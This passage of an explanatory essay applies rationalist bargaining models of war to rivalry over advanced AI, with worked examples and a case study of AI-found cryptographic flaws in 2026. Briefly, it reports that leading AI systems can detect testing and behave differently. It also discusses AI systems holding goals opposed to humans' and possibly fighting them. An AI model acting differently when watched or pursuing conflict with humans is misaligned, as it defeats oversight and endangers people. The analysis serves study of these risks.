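# Rationalist explanations of war and conflicts between actors with advanced AI

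## Why would actors who both lose by war fight one?

The bargaining theory of war, the standard account in political science of why states fight, treats war as a failed negotiation. Two sides want the same thing, such as a province or a trade route, and either could try to take it by force. Both would lose men and money in a war, whoever won, so both should prefer to settle beforehand on roughly the terms the war would have produced. The theory tries to explain why wars happen anyway, without assuming that the people who start them are irrational.

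Fearon (1995), in *Rationalist Explanations for War*, gave the theory the form that most later writers use. Before then, according to Lake and Wan (2025), in *Paradigm Shift*, scholars explained a war by finding out what somebody hoped to gain from it, such as territory or prestige. The trouble is that most pairs of states never fight, including some pairs with serious quarrels. Motives for war are common and wars are rare, so a motive cannot be the whole explanation. Lake and Wan judge that the bargaining view has now displaced the older one, and they cite its place in textbooks as confirmation. (The textbook they name is one that Lake co-wrote, so this is weaker evidence than it sounds.)

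Writers on AI have used the theory to ask whether far stronger AI would make war more likely. The parties might be states racing to build such AI, humans and AI systems with conflicting aims, or AI systems facing one another. Each case first raises Fearon's question of what stops two sides from settling when both would lose by fighting.

### The bargaining range

Suppose two sides, A and B, are competing for a prize worth 1 to each. If they fight, A wins the whole prize with probability p, and B wins it with probability 1 − p. Whoever wins, fighting costs A an amount a > 0 and B an amount b > 0. The expected value of war is then p − a for A and 1 − p − b for B.

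Now suppose they split the prize peacefully, with a share x for A and 1 − x for B. A prefers the split to war if x is more than p − a. B prefers it if 1 − x is more than 1 − p − b, which is the same as x being less than p + b. So both sides prefer peace at every split where

p − a < x < p + b.

This is the bargaining range, the set of peaceful divisions that both sides prefer to fighting. Its width is a + b, the combined cost of the war, and since both costs are positive the range always contains something. (Where the formula runs below 0 or above 1, the range simply stops at nothing or everything.)

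Suppose A and B dispute a prize worth 100, A has a 70% chance of winning a war over it, and each side would lose 10 by fighting. War is then worth, on average, 70 − 10 = 60 to A and 30 − 10 = 20 to B. A gains from any settlement that gives it more than 60, and B gains from any that leaves it more than 20, which means less than 80 for A. Both sides therefore prefer any settlement that gives A between 60 and 80 to war. If A gets 70 and B gets 30, each is 10 better off than it would expect to be by fighting, because it avoids the losses of war.

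A change in relative strength shifts the range but doesn't eliminate it. If A's chance of winning rises to 85%, the range runs from 75 to 95. B gets a worse deal, but still one it prefers to war. Lake and Wan conclude more generally that power affects who gains more from a settlement but not the probability of war. This contradicts much ordinary thinking about the balance of power, which holds either that an even match is more dangerous or that a lopsided one is.

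Fearon defines the costs a and b relative to the value of what the sides are fighting over, so the same destruction counts for less when the prize is bigger. If the prize is worth 1,000 instead of 100, with the same 70% chance of winning and cost of 10 each, the range of deals both sides prefer to war runs from 690 to 710. That is a fiftieth of the prize, down from a fifth, and a mistake of two percentage points about the chance of winning is as large as the whole range. Deals still exist, but they are much easier to miss. If the first state to build vastly superior AI would win nearly everything, the prize would be of this kind.

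### Explanations that stop short

Most of Fearon's article criticizes explanations that other scholars already accepted. One was anarchy, which in political science means that no authority stands above states to enforce their agreements. Kenneth Waltz, the leading theorist of this view, had argued that war occurs because nothing prevents it. Fearon replies that the absence of such an authority explains why a state is free to use force, but not why it would fight when a better deal is available. In the example, A and B have no authority above them, and the splits from 60 to 80 are still available.

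An expected profit for one side is also not enough to explain war. Suppose A and B each hold 50 of the 100 today. War is worth 60 to A, so A expects to gain 10 by attacking, and many accounts of particular wars end at this point. But war is worth only 20 to B, so B would much rather hand over 15 than be attacked. That deal would leave A with 65 and B with 35, which is more than either expects from war. A's expected gain therefore explains why A makes a demand, but not why anyone fights over it. If both sides agree on the odds, they cannot both expect more from war than from any deal, because their expected values from war add up to 80 and there is 100 to share.

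If they disagree on the odds, the arithmetic changes. The historian Geoffrey Blainey held that wars usually begin when two nations disagree about their relative strength. Say A puts its own chance of winning at 90%, while B puts its own at 60%. A now wants at least 80 and B wants at least 50, and no division of 100 can satisfy both. (In general the two estimates must add up to more than 1, by more than the combined cost of the war as a fraction of the prize.)

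Fearon accepts that two sides can end up at war because they misjudge their chances, but asks why they would stay wrong. Each knows that the other has military secrets, so each should distrust its own estimate. Both would gain by pooling what they know, since an agreed estimate would reveal the deals that both prefer to war. They would also gain by correcting mistakes about each other's willingness to fight. German leaders in 1914 misjudged what Russia and Britain would do if Austria attacked Serbia, which raises the question of why they didn't just ask. Ignorance can't explain a war by itself if the two sides could cure it by talking, so there must also be a reason that talking doesn't work.

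One objection is that two competent general staffs can study the same facts and still disagree, because war is complicated. Fearon counts this as a limit on people's reasoning and excludes it from a strictly rationalist account, because on the standard definition he uses, two fully rational actors with the same information reach the same estimate. He acknowledges that if secrets were the usual source of disagreement about strength, a rational leader facing a stubborn opponent should conclude that the opponent is probably stronger than expected. Diplomatic records should then show leaders reasoning that way during crises, but Fearon did not know of a single clear instance. He concedes that errors of reasoning may account for more of these disagreements than secrets do, which would limit how much of the historical record his theory can explain.

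### What can block a deal

Fearon is left with three possible causes. The first is private information, which one side has about its own strength or willingness to fight and the other lacks. It can lead to war when the side that has it also has reason to bluff or conceal it. The second is a commitment problem, in which a deal that both sides prefer to war fails because one side would later gain by breaking it. The third is indivisible stakes, which the sides cannot split, share or compensate each other for in a way both accept, so there may be no workable settlement that both prefer to war. Fearon found this third cause the least convincing, and the political scientist Robert Powell later treated it as a form of commitment problem.

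Anarchy comes back in here, with a narrower job. It matters where a deal depends on a promise that nobody can enforce.

The cause of a war affects how it can end. Jackson and Morelli (2009), in *The Reasons for Wars*, note that fighting reveals how strong each side is, so a war that began over hidden strength can end in a settlement once battles have revealed that strength, provided the sides can trust each other to keep the terms. A war that began because nobody could enforce a promise can't end this way, and may last until one side wins or the losses become overwhelming for everyone.

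States always have secrets and always lack a world government, yet they are usually at peace. Fearon accepts that these constant conditions cannot explain why one crisis ends in war and another does not. Crises differ in how large the costs of war are, how far and how fast the odds of winning are about to change, and how much each side can hide. A rationalist argument that AI makes war more likely therefore has to show that AI changes one of these quantities enough to keep the sides from finding a deal or trusting it. Showing that AI is powerful or that rivals fear it is not enough.

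### What the model assumes and leaves out

The proof that a range exists assumes that the prize is divisible and that both sides recognise there is some true probability of winning, even if neither knows it. It also depends on their attitudes to risk. The formula above assumes they are risk-neutral, meaning they value a sure 50 as much as an even chance of 100 or nothing. If they are risk-averse and prefer the sure 50, the range is wider, and both sides prefer some deals to war even when war costs nothing.

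The range of deals that both sides prefer to war can shrink or disappear if the actors like risk. Suppose A values a share of the prize by its square, so that half the prize is worth a quarter of the whole. War is still worth 0.6 to A, but A now needs about 77.5 out of 100 to match it, and the range shrinks to between 77.5 and 80. If B values shares the same way, B needs about 44.7. Together they need about 122 out of 100, so no deal can satisfy both. Fearon thinks few leaders have been this risk-seeking, since a taste for such gambles tends to end in the loss of the state and the regime, though he allows that Hitler may have been.

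The most important assumption is that each side is a single actor. In real states, leaders can order wars without bearing the losses themselves. Fearon sets this aside, though he calls it very important in practice. Jackson and Morelli's *Political Bias and War* models it by comparing what the decision-maker stands to lose and gain from war with what the country does. When the two match and treaties are enforceable, some payment can always prevent the war, but when they differ, sometimes no payment can.

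In the running example, if A's leader personally feels only 1 of the 10 that war costs, the leader will settle for anything above 69, which leaves a bargaining range from 69 to 80. Shielding the leader from the costs narrows the range but cannot by itself eliminate it. If fighting also brings the leader glory or a safer hold on office worth 15, war is worth 84 to the leader. B will never concede more than 80, so no deal is possible.

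Having more than two parties can also lead to war. Jackson and Morelli imagine three equally strong countries, any two of which could defeat the third with little loss. If each holds a third of the world's resources, two of them can attack the other and take half each. Under any other division, some pair would also gain by attacking the third, so war can follow even when everyone is fully informed and all agreements are enforceable. A race for advanced AI may well involve more than two actors, and the two-sided model doesn't cover this problem.

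Finally, a peaceful bargain need not be fair, because bargaining protects each side only from doing worse than it would if talks broke down. If B held 50 before the dispute began, every settlement in the range leaves it with at least 10 less. Mohseni (2026) argues in *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable under Capability Asymmetry* that humans and AI systems can both accept an agreement that wastes nothing and still leaves the weaker party worse off than if the two had never met.

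### Putting AI into the model

Advanced AI means AI that matches or exceeds people at most cognitive tasks. Other writers use overlapping terms. *Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) uses "powerful AI" for AI that outperforms humans at most or all such tasks. Goldstein's *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?* uses "artificial general intelligence" for systems that can replace human labour across much of the economy. "Superintelligence" means AI far beyond human ability.

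Fearon's model applies to conflicts between states with little change, with AI as a source of military strength and perhaps also what the states are fighting over. Patell and Guest study this case and worry that a rival would attack the United States to stop it from getting too far ahead.

Conflict between humans and AI systems is a stranger case because the AI side is less obviously a party. Mohseni argues that AI systems can be one if they behave as if they had preferences that can differ from ours, whatever their inner lives are like. Each side must also be able to affect how the other fares, and what each gets must depend on what would happen without an agreement. Goldstein adds that the AI side would not need a government, since loosely coordinated systems could fight something closer to a civil war. But he restricts his analysis to AI with roughly human-level power, and compares more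 lopsided conflicts to people stepping on anthills. The formula shows why the restriction matters. If A has a 99% chance of winning at a cost of 0.1, and B's cost stays at 10, A will accept nothing below 98.9. B's expected payoff from fighting is negative, so it would take any settlement. A bargaining range still exists, but any deal within it amounts to surrender by B.

AI systems might also bargain with one another, and even very capable systems may miss some of the deals that human diplomats miss. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) argues that some bargaining failures come from the parties' incentives to keep information to themselves, which greater ability does not remove.

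Much of the argument about states depends on the idea of a decisive strategic advantage, which is enough superiority for one actor to get its way against all others and to keep doing so. In the model, that actor's chance of winning stays close to 1 and its cost of fighting stays close to zero. Nuclear weapons are the main obstacle to such an advantage. If B can answer any attack with a devastating strike, fighting might cost A 200 for a prize worth 100, so A would rather have nothing than fight. Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace told 80,000 Hours that nuclear deterrence is therefore a key check on even the most technologically powerful states.

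Patell and Guest think it far from clear that AI could remove that check, because the leading state would have to reduce the expected damage from retaliation below a disastrous level, and many demanding technical conditions would have to hold at once. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) adds that slow progress in robotics could hold back the manufacture of new weapons, and doubts that any country could build a large enough lead while AI companies' security is far too weak to keep out a determined state. However, AI Frontiers' *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence* argues that by the mid-2030s AI could cut the cost of military hardware tenfold, enough to make a disarming nuclear strike realistic. Oscar Delaney, in *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war*, puts the chance above 50% that a country would gain a decisive advantage if it alone built superintelligence.

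These are all judgements about weapons that do not exist yet, and Delaney's figure is a personal estimate. Who is right may not matter much for the risk of war because, as Patell and Guest point out, a government that merely believes its rival is about to gain such an advantage already has a reason to consider attacking.

How long that government has to decide depends on the speed of the transition from today's AI to far stronger AI. A fast transition takes weeks or months, and a slow one takes years to decades. The usual argument for a fast transition is the "intelligence explosion", in which AI systems improve AI systems and each improvement speeds up the next. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) notes that superintelligence could then arrive much sooner, and that AIs able to copy themselves could far outnumber people. In the model, speed is the rate at which p,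 A's chance of winning, changes. If p climbs from 50% to 90% over twenty years, it rises by an average of two percentage points a year, and the sides can adjust their settlement along the way. If the same climb takes two months, they may get only one chance to negotiate before it is over.

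## How does hidden information about AI capability lead to war?

A side that gets only one chance to negotiate needs to know what the other side will accept. That depends on how strong the other side is, which is often hidden. Suppose A and B again dispute a prize worth 100, and war would cost each of them 10. B has a 20% chance of winning a war if it is weak and a 60% chance if it is strong. Only B knows which it is. War is worth 20 − 10 = 10 to a weak B and 60 − 10 = 50 to a strong one.

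A makes one offer, and B either accepts it or fights. Assume that B accepts an offer that just matches what it expects from war. A can offer 50, which B will accept whether it is weak or strong, leaving A with 50. Or A can make a tough offer of 10, which only a weak B will accept. An offer in between would give a weak B more than it needs, and a strong B would still fight. If B accepts the tough offer, A keeps 90. If B fights, A has a 40% chance of winning a war that costs it 10, so it expects 30.

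Let q be the chance that B is weak. The tough offer is worth 90q + 30(1 − q) = 30 + 60q to A, which is more than the 50 A would keep by offering B 50 when q is above one third. At even odds the tough offer is worth 60, so A makes it, and war follows if B is strong, which is half the time. Neither side has reasoned badly. A and a strong B would both have preferred any split that gave B between 50 and 70 to war, and A would have offered 50 if it had known B was strong.

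If a strong B has only a 30% chance of winning, it will accept 20. The safe offer now leaves A with 80, while the tough offer leaves it with 90 if B is weak and an expected 60 if B is strong. The tough offer is better only when q, the probability that B is weak, is above two thirds, so at even odds A makes the safe offer and there is no war. A is as unsure as before whether B is weak or strong, but the difference now matters less.

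In general, the tough offer is better when

q > (a + b) / (a + b + d),

where a and b are the costs of war to each side as fractions of the prize, and d is the difference between a strong B's chance of winning and a weak B's. In the following examples, a weak B always has a 20% chance.

| Cost of war to each side | Strong B's chance of winning | Safe offer | A makes the tough offer if the chance that B is weak is above |
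|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 30% | 20 | 67% |
| 10 | 60% | 50 | 33% |
| 10 | 90% | 80 | 22% |
| 20 | 60% | 40 | 50% |

A larger prize makes A more willing to risk war, because the costs of war are smaller relative to the prize. If the prize is worth 1,000 and war still costs each side 10, the 33% in the second row falls to about 5%. Even if A were 90% sure that B was strong, it would make the tough offer, and war would follow nine times in ten.

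In Fearon's version, A is unsure about B's costs of fighting rather than B's strength, but A faces the same trade-off. A larger demand gains A more if B gives in but makes B more likely to fight. Fearon concludes that Blainey was wrong to think wars require a disagreement about relative strength. Two sides can agree on their odds of winning and still fight because one misjudges how much the other is willing to suffer.

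*War Is in the Error Term* argues that in this kind of model, a crisis that ends in war may look beforehand just like one that ends in peace. At even odds, for example, A makes the same offer whichever B it faces. Explaining why a particular crisis led to war is then like explaining why a coin came up heads. The theory can identify conditions that make war more likely, such as a large d, but it can't predict which disputes will end in war.

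### Could a better procedure prevent the war?

A single take-it-or-leave-it offer is an artificial way to negotiate. A might hope to do better by starting low and raising its offer if B refuses, but a weak B that expects a second offer will refuse the first, just as a strong B would. Fey and Ramsay, in *Uncertainty and Incentives in Crisis Bargaining* (2011), worked out what any procedure could achieve, including long haggling and arbitration, as long as either side can still walk away and fight. They used the revelation principle, a theorem that any outcome of a procedure can also be reached by a simpler one in which each side reports its private information and has no reason to lie. So if no truthful procedure always keeps the peace, no procedure does.

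The same argument applies to the example. In a procedure that never ends in war, a weak B must do at least as well on average as a strong B, since otherwise it would copy the strong one. A strong B needs at least 50, so both types must get at least 50 and A can keep at most 50. If A fought instead, it would expect 70 against a weak B and 30 against a strong one. If q is the probability that B is weak, A's expected payoff from war is 30 + 40q, which is more than 50 when q is above one half.

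So when q is between one third and one half, an arbitrator who proposed an even split could prevent a war that A's own offer would risk. When q is above one half, no procedure can guarantee peace unless an outsider adds to the prize. If q is 60%, A expects 54 from fighting, so the outsider would have to add 4.

Fey and Ramsay found that secrets about the costs of war are less dangerous than secrets about strength. If both sides know that A has a 70% chance of winning, and only their costs are secret, an arbitrator can propose a 70–30 split. Both will accept it whatever their costs are, because it gives them what they expect from war without the losses. This doesn't work when the odds are secret. Secrecy about AI capability could hide both costs and odds, but much of the concern is about the odds. A state with an AI system that can disable its enemy's air defences has a better chance of winning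 than its visible forces suggest.

### Why doesn't B just tell A?

Suppose A offered 50 to any rival that claimed to be strong and 10 to any that admitted being weak. A weak B would gain 40 by lying, so every B would claim to be strong and A would learn nothing. Fearon proves the general point. If an announcement costs nothing, A will make the same demand whatever B announces, and the risk of war stays as it was. (The proof leaves aside cases in which A picks its demand at random.)

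This is also how he explains why German leaders in 1914 did not ask what Russia and Britain would do. On 21 July Russia's foreign minister, without being asked, warned the German ambassador that Russia could not tolerate military measures against Serbia. But Germany's foreign secretary had already predicted "some blustering in St. Petersburg", and the warning had little effect in Berlin.

The German chancellor, Bethmann Hollweg, hid how firmly Germany supported Austria's plans and avoided asking Britain direct questions, because he didn't want Germany to look like the aggressor. Fearon thinks the British foreign secretary may therefore not have seen the need for a stronger warning until 29 July, when it had become harder for Austria to back down.

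A costly signal is more believable than an announcement because its burdens or risks would deter a side that lacked the intentions, or in this case the strength, that it is meant to show. Fearon's examples include building weapons, mobilising troops, signing alliances and making public threats that would embarrass a leader who did not carry them out. Some of these actions are convincing because they make war more likely, which a bluffing state fears more than one that is ready to fight. A state may therefore have to risk a war to prove that it would fight one. Fearon adds that a rising state may even seek a war to show that it is stronger than others realise.

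Strong states also have a reason to hide their strength. In 1904 Russia's leaders were almost certain that they could beat Japan, while Japan's chief of staff put his country's chances at fifty-fifty if it attacked at once. Japan had much better intelligence about Russian forces in the region and knew how much its largely untested army had improved. According to Fearon, most historians agree that Japan would have compromised if Russia had been willing to do the same. But the Russians had no reason to believe a Japanese boast, and Japan might have ruined its plan for winning by explaining it.

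In the example, suppose that a strong B has a 60% chance of winning if its methods stay secret, but only a 40% chance if it reveals them, because A could then prepare. After a full disclosure, war is worth 30 to B, so A offers 30. If B stays silent, A makes its tough offer and B fights, which is worth 50 to B. B therefore does better by staying silent, even though this leads to war. Conditional disclosure, which means revealing private information only to a party already bound not to exploit it, would remove this problem, but Japan had no way to arrange it. Fearon acknowledges that nobody had yet worked out the theory of this kind of concealment, and he presents it as a plausible but unproven cause of disagreements about strength.

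### What can rivals see of each other's AI?

Some of a country's strengths in AI are easy to see. Satellites can photograph data centres, and analysts can use the images and public records to estimate how much computing power the centres contain. Delaney points out that it is much harder to tell from a distance which algorithms are running there and what the resulting models can do. This will get harder still if developers wait longer to release their best models.

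*Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, by Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, similarly argues that AI "escapes easy counting", unlike planes or missiles. They add that current measures of AI capability are imprecise and often wrong, and that leading systems can frequently tell when someone is testing them and sometimes behave differently as a result. They conclude that two sides might go to war, each believing it had a good chance of winning.

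Only some uncertainty about AI capability comes from private information. A developer has private information after months of testing a model that outsiders have never used. If nobody knows what a model can do, including its developer, neither side knows more than the other, and both can weigh the same possibilities and settle on that basis. Two governments that interpret the same test results differently don't have private information either, and Fearon's theory leaves such disagreements out.

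Secret hacking is a clearer case. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* describes a state that enters a confrontation without knowing that its rival has already broken into its systems. The rival can't use the break-in to win concessions without revealing it, which would let the victim start repairs. Japan faced the same problem in 1904, and AI that is good at finding security flaws would make it more common.

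Spying partly offsets the secrecy. Delaney expects a state with some spies inside its rival's leading AI project to have a decent idea of the rival's capabilities and plans. Even an unreliable spy can make war much less likely. In the earlier case, A thinks B is equally likely to be weak or strong. If A has a spy whose reports are right four times in five, a report that B is strong lowers the chance that B is weak to 20%, so A plays safe. If the spy reports that B is weak, A makes the tough offer, and one time in five B is actually strong and fights. The overall chance of war falls from 50% to 10%.

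*Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* mentions that some analysts expect espionage to make any lead in AI short-lived. That would also help in the model, because a rival that can copy what it finds will not stay far behind, so d will be smaller. How much either effect would help depends on how long the uncertainty lasts. The political scientist Sarah Kreps has argued that faster development could make relations between states more stable by shortening the ambiguous period before advanced AI.

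### The cryptographic findings of 2026

AI companies can have capabilities that foreign governments cannot assess, as a recent case shows. On 5 December 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) announced that their researchers, while testing unreleased models, had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The companies had reported the weaknesses to the US government and restricted access to the findings. They did not publish their methods or the exact dates of the discoveries. They said the weaknesses posed no immediate threat to the public and were not shared by the new US "post-quantum" standards, which are meant to withstand quantum computers. *The world is not ending* (Caputo, Pantazi and Kay, 2026) reported that a week of conflicting warnings had rattled markets by the time of the announcement.

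A foreign government learns from the announcement that two American companies have AI models that can find such weaknesses. It does not learn exactly which systems are vulnerable, how much work an attack would take, or how long the US government has known about the weaknesses. That last fact matters because the foreign government could use it to estimate how long its own messages might have been readable.

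Anthropic had been much more open in July, when its *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) described two attacks found with its model Claude Mythos Preview. One significantly weakens HAWK, a digital signature scheme designed to resist quantum computers. The other works against a simplified version of AES, a widely used cipher. Neither attack affected any system in use, so publishing them gave attackers little help. The December findings concern cryptography that people rely on now, and publishing the methods could have helped attackers before it was replaced. The companies therefore had a good reason for secrecy unrelated to war, but their secrecy leaves a rival just as uncertain as a military secret would.

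Even the limited announcement reduces whatever military value the weaknesses have, because a rival government can protect itself from them by moving its systems to the post-quantum standards. Anthropic and OpenAI support the US government's call for a faster move to those standards and plan to finish moving their own systems in the first half of 2027. Japan kept quiet in 1904 because disclosure would have helped its opponent prepare, whereas the companies disclosed as much as they did because they wanted people to prepare.

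Americans have the same difficulty judging Chinese AI. AsiaOne's *Chinese AI models help find encryption flaws as global security fears mount* (2026) describes a report by researchers in Finland and China, who credited Chinese models with helping to find 63 weaknesses, 25 of them critical, in proposed Chinese data security standards. A model from the startup Z.AI contributed to 56 of the 63. China had published the proposals so that researchers worldwide could test them, and they are not yet in wide use. The results therefore show only the minimum these models can do, not whether a Chinese lab has also found weaknesses in current systems and kept them secret. Anthropic and OpenAI warn that "American labs are not the only research labs".

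Nothing in the public record suggests that these findings brought war closer. In the model, they would matter only if they changed a side's chance of winning or its costs, and outsiders don't know enough to estimate either.

### Can openness make things worse?

If A could see exactly how strong B was, it would offer 10 to a weak B and 50 to a strong one, and there would be no war. Delaney accepts that more shared knowledge about the most advanced AI probably reduces the risk of war, other things being equal, but does not think this is obvious. A country that learns more about a rival's progress may become more worried, and so more likely to attack.

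Partial openness can also cause war in the model without anyone becoming alarmed. Suppose A starts out believing that there is a 30% chance that B is weak. Because that is below one third, A plays safe and there is no war. Now give A the same spy, whose reports are right four times in five. When the spy reports that B is weak, A's estimate that B is weak rises to about 63%, and A makes the tough offer. If B is actually strong, they fight. A gains on average from having the spy, but the chance of war rises from zero to 14%, which is how often the spy reports that a strong B is weak. The same spy cut the risk from 50% to 10% when A started at even odds. The effect of better information therefore depends on what A would have done without it, and only complete information removes the risk in both cases.

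China's response to American progress in 2026 is some evidence for Delaney's worry. In June, *Mutually assured disruption?* (Shen, 2026) reported that Zhou Hongyi, founder of the Chinese security company 360, had called Anthropic's Mythos a "cyber nuclear weapon" that China could not safely leave in American hands alone. By August, Chinese officials privately feared that someone could turn the model, which they could not obtain, into an offensive weapon, according to *China is quietly anxious about Anthropic's Mythos* (Stan, 2026). In September, *China spy chief points at US AI models in cyber threat warning* (Martin, 2026) reported that Chen Yixin, China's minister of state security, had named Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber as signs of a "disruptive upgrade" in hacking ability, though he did not accuse anyone of using either model against China.

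These reactions show that known capabilities can alarm a rival and lead to calls to match them, but not that openness makes an attack more likely. China knew that Mythos existed but had no access to it, so part of the alarm may have come from what Chinese officials could not check. Some of the alarm may also have had little to do with the United States. Gulf News' *AI 'warning shots' focus Beijing on national security risks* (2026) reported that AI agents acting without oversight would rank very high among Beijing's concerns. Both governments face this danger, and learning about it could give them a reason to cooperate.

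The effect of openness also depends on what it reveals. If A learns that B is strong now, A offers more and avoids a war. If A learns that B is weak now but will be strong next year, A knows what B would accept today but also has a reason to attack before B grows stronger.

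## Why can a coming AI advantage make a peace deal fail?

Two sides can go to war even if both know exactly how strong each is today, how strong each will be next year, and what the other wants. If one side is about to become much stronger, the other may be unable to rely on any settlement they reach now, because that side could rewrite it once it is stronger.

In *War as a Commitment Problem* (2006), Powell argues that secrets alone do not explain the outbreak of the Second World War very well. British leaders in the 1930s were deeply unsure of Hitler's aims and made larger and larger concessions to try to satisfy him. Britain became readier to fight as it learned more, whereas learning more should have led to a deal if ignorance had been the only problem. A few days before the war, the foreign secretary, Lord Halifax, wrote that if Hitler really wanted land in the east, "I don't see any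 way of accommodating him". Powell concludes that explaining some wars requires a cause that would operate even between fully informed opponents, and he looks for it in commitment problems.

### Why the promise fails

Fearon models the problem as a series of periods, which are years in this example. The prize yields 1 each year to whoever holds it. Both sides care less about later years, so a gain next year is worth d times the same gain now, with d between 0 and 1. This d is not the one in the earlier formula for tough offers. If d is 0.9, holding the prize forever is worth 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + ... = 1/(1 − d) = 10.

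Each year A proposes a split of the prize, and B either accepts it or fights. Whoever wins a war keeps the whole prize for good. A is the rising side, and its chance of winning a war is p1 this year, then rises to p2 next year and stays there. B is the declining side and would suffer a one-time loss of c from a war.

By attacking this year, B can expect

(1 − p1)/(1 − d) − c.

If B waits, A can drive a harder bargain from next year on. A will leave B just enough to match what B could then expect from war, which is (1 − p2)/(1 − d) − c. A can try to make up for this by being generous now, but the most it can give B this year is the whole prize, worth 1. So peace is worth at most

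1 + d × [(1 − p2)/(1 − d) − c]

to B, which attacks if the first expression is larger than the second. Multiplied by 1 − d, the two become 1 − p1 − (1 − d)c and 1 − d·p2 − d(1 − d)c. Rearranging the terms gives Fearon's condition for war:

d·p2 − p1 > (1 − d)²·c.

If d = 0.9, p1 = 0.5, p2 = 0.9 and c = 0.5, an attack now gives B half of 10, less 0.5, which is 4.5. Next year a war would be worth only 1 − 0.5 = 0.5 to B, so A will leave B just 5% of the prize each year from then on, which is worth 0.5 in total next year and 0.45 today. Even if A hands over this year's entire prize, peace gives B only 1 + 0.45 = 1.45, so B attacks.

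If war also lowers A's payoff by 0.5, each side expects 4.5 from fighting, so both would prefer an even split for ever, which would give each of them 5. A would gladly promise this split, but from next year it could take 95% of the prize and B would accept that rather than fight. Even if A gave B everything this year, it would still have to give B about 39% in every later year to match what B expects from war, although B could by then insist on only 5%.

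A smaller shift doesn't prevent a deal, because this year's concession can make up for B's later losses. In the following cases, d, p1 and c are unchanged, so an attack is always worth 4.5 to B.

| A's chance of winning from next year | B's yearly share from next year | Most that peace can give B | Does B attack? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 45% | 5.05 | No |
| 55% | 40% | 4.60 | No |
| 60% | 35% | 4.15 | Yes |
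| 70% | 25% | 3.25 | Yes |
| 90% | 5% | 1.45 | Yes |

The break-even point is about 56%. Raising the cost of war hardly changes it, because B loses roughly c either way, as damage if it fights now or as a worse settlement next year, when A can exploit B's reluctance to fight.

Fearon stresses that the declining side, here B, attacks because it fears the peace it will have to accept once A is stronger, not because it expects A to attack later. His example is the 1991 war over Kuwait. Control of Gulf oil would have given Iraq a great deal of bargaining power over the United States, which depended on that oil, though nobody thought Iraq would go on to invade the country. B doesn't need to think A is especially greedy or dishonest, only that A will use a strong position once it has one.

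German leaders had a similar fear in 1914, when Russia's army was growing. A stronger Russia could have pushed harder in the Balkans without attacking anyone, and German and Austrian leaders thought this might break up Austria-Hungary. Fearon thinks a Russian promise of restraint would have been too obviously unenforceable to be worth proposing. In his account, the fear made German leaders more willing to risk war. He does not claim that it caused the war by itself, since they seem to have hoped at first that Russia would accept Austria's demands on Serbia.

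### When nothing is left afterwards

Fearon's formula holds only if B could still gain something by fighting later. In the example, a war next year is worth 1 − c to B. If c is 2, that value is −1, so A can take the whole prize and B will not resist.

A decisive strategic advantage takes this to its limit. With p2 close to 1, B has nothing to gain from a later war however cheap it is. Peace gives B this year's prize and then nothing, so it is worth 1, while an attack is worth 5 − c. B therefore attacks unless war would cost it more than 4, out of a total stake of 10. (The formula, applied where it does not hold, would put the limit at 40, or four times everything at stake.)

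The limit rises if defeat is worse than getting nothing. Patell and Guest use "trampling" to mean that a state with a decisive advantage ends another country's existence as a state. Suppose B counts this as a loss of 5 on top of losing the prize, and expects the same fate if it fights now and loses. Peace followed by trampling is worth 1 − 4.5 = −3.5 to B. An attack is worth 5 − 2.5 − c, because B has an even chance of losing. B therefore attacks unless war costs more than 6.

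In *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war*, Delaney argues that a country that breaks a treaty today can expect other countries to trade and cooperate with it less, which gives it some reason to keep its word. Nobody could punish a country with a decisive advantage in this way, so a treaty it signed beforehand would depend on its goodwill. Delaney adds that other countries might welcome a rival's superintelligence if they could be sure of sharing the wealth and staying independent, and would much prefer that to risking a nuclear war.

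### Large, rapid shifts

In Fearon's model A makes every offer, but B would do better by attacking now even if it could name the terms next year. A would still refuse anything worth less to it than war, which by then would be worth 9 − 0.5 = 8.5. That leaves at most 1.5 for B, which is worth 1.35 today. Even if B also got the whole prize this year, its total would be 2.35, far below the 4.5 it expects from attacking.

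Powell builds his general condition on this ceiling. A rising side can't credibly promise to accept less than it could secure by fighting. Let F be what A could secure by fighting this year, F′ what it could secure next year, G what B could secure this year, and S the value of the whole stream. War follows if

d·F′ − F > S − (F + G).

The left side measures how far power shifts in one period. The right side is the surplus from peace, which is what remains of the total after each actor gets as much as it could by fighting. In the example, the shift is 7.65 − 4.5 = 3.15 and the surplus is 10 − 9 = 1, so no credible offer can keep the peace. Powell calls the cause "large, rapid shifts" in power. If the same total shift is spread over many periods, the shift in each period can be smaller than the surplus.

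Powell also changes the model so that war permanently destroys a fraction f of the prize, which he thinks may be more natural than a one-off loss. A one-off loss matters less the more the sides care about the future, because the prize lasts forever. With permanent destruction, if the sides care almost as much about next year as about this one, B attacks when A's chance of winning is about to jump by more than f/(1 − f). If war destroys a tenth of the prize, a jump of more than about 11 percentage points is enough. If it destroys a quarter, the threshold is about 33 points, and if it destroys half, no jump is large enough.

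This is more reassuring than Fearon's version, but it depends on a later war being as destructive as one now. If it would be, A would give B something next year to avoid the damage. If A had a decisive advantage, it could win with almost no losses and would not have that reason to give B anything.

The same condition explains pre-emptive war, in which a side strikes first because it thinks an attack is imminent. In the earlier example of a single prize of 100, with even odds and a cost of 10 to each side, suppose that whoever strikes first wins 65% of the time. Each side can then expect 55 from a surprise attack, and no division of the 100 gives both sides that much. Both would still prefer an even split to war, but neither can trust the other to wait. A side that chooses to talk gives its opponent the chance to strike first, which is itself a sudden shift in power. Fearon doubts that first-strike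 advantages are often large enough to rule out every deal, and thinks they more often make other causes of war worse by narrowing the bargaining range.

Concessions can shift power too. In 1939 Stalin demanded some small islands in the Gulf of Finland, apparently to protect Leningrad. The Finns refused largely because they thought he would use the islands to press for more, and the Soviet Union attacked. Fearon later found that such disputes need not end in war if each concession changes the odds of winning a war only slightly, since the sides can keep adjusting the terms. Powell shows that the danger comes from concessions that change those odds abruptly. A demand that a country hand over its most capable AI model, or stop training new ones, could require such a concession.

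### Advantages that a state chooses to build

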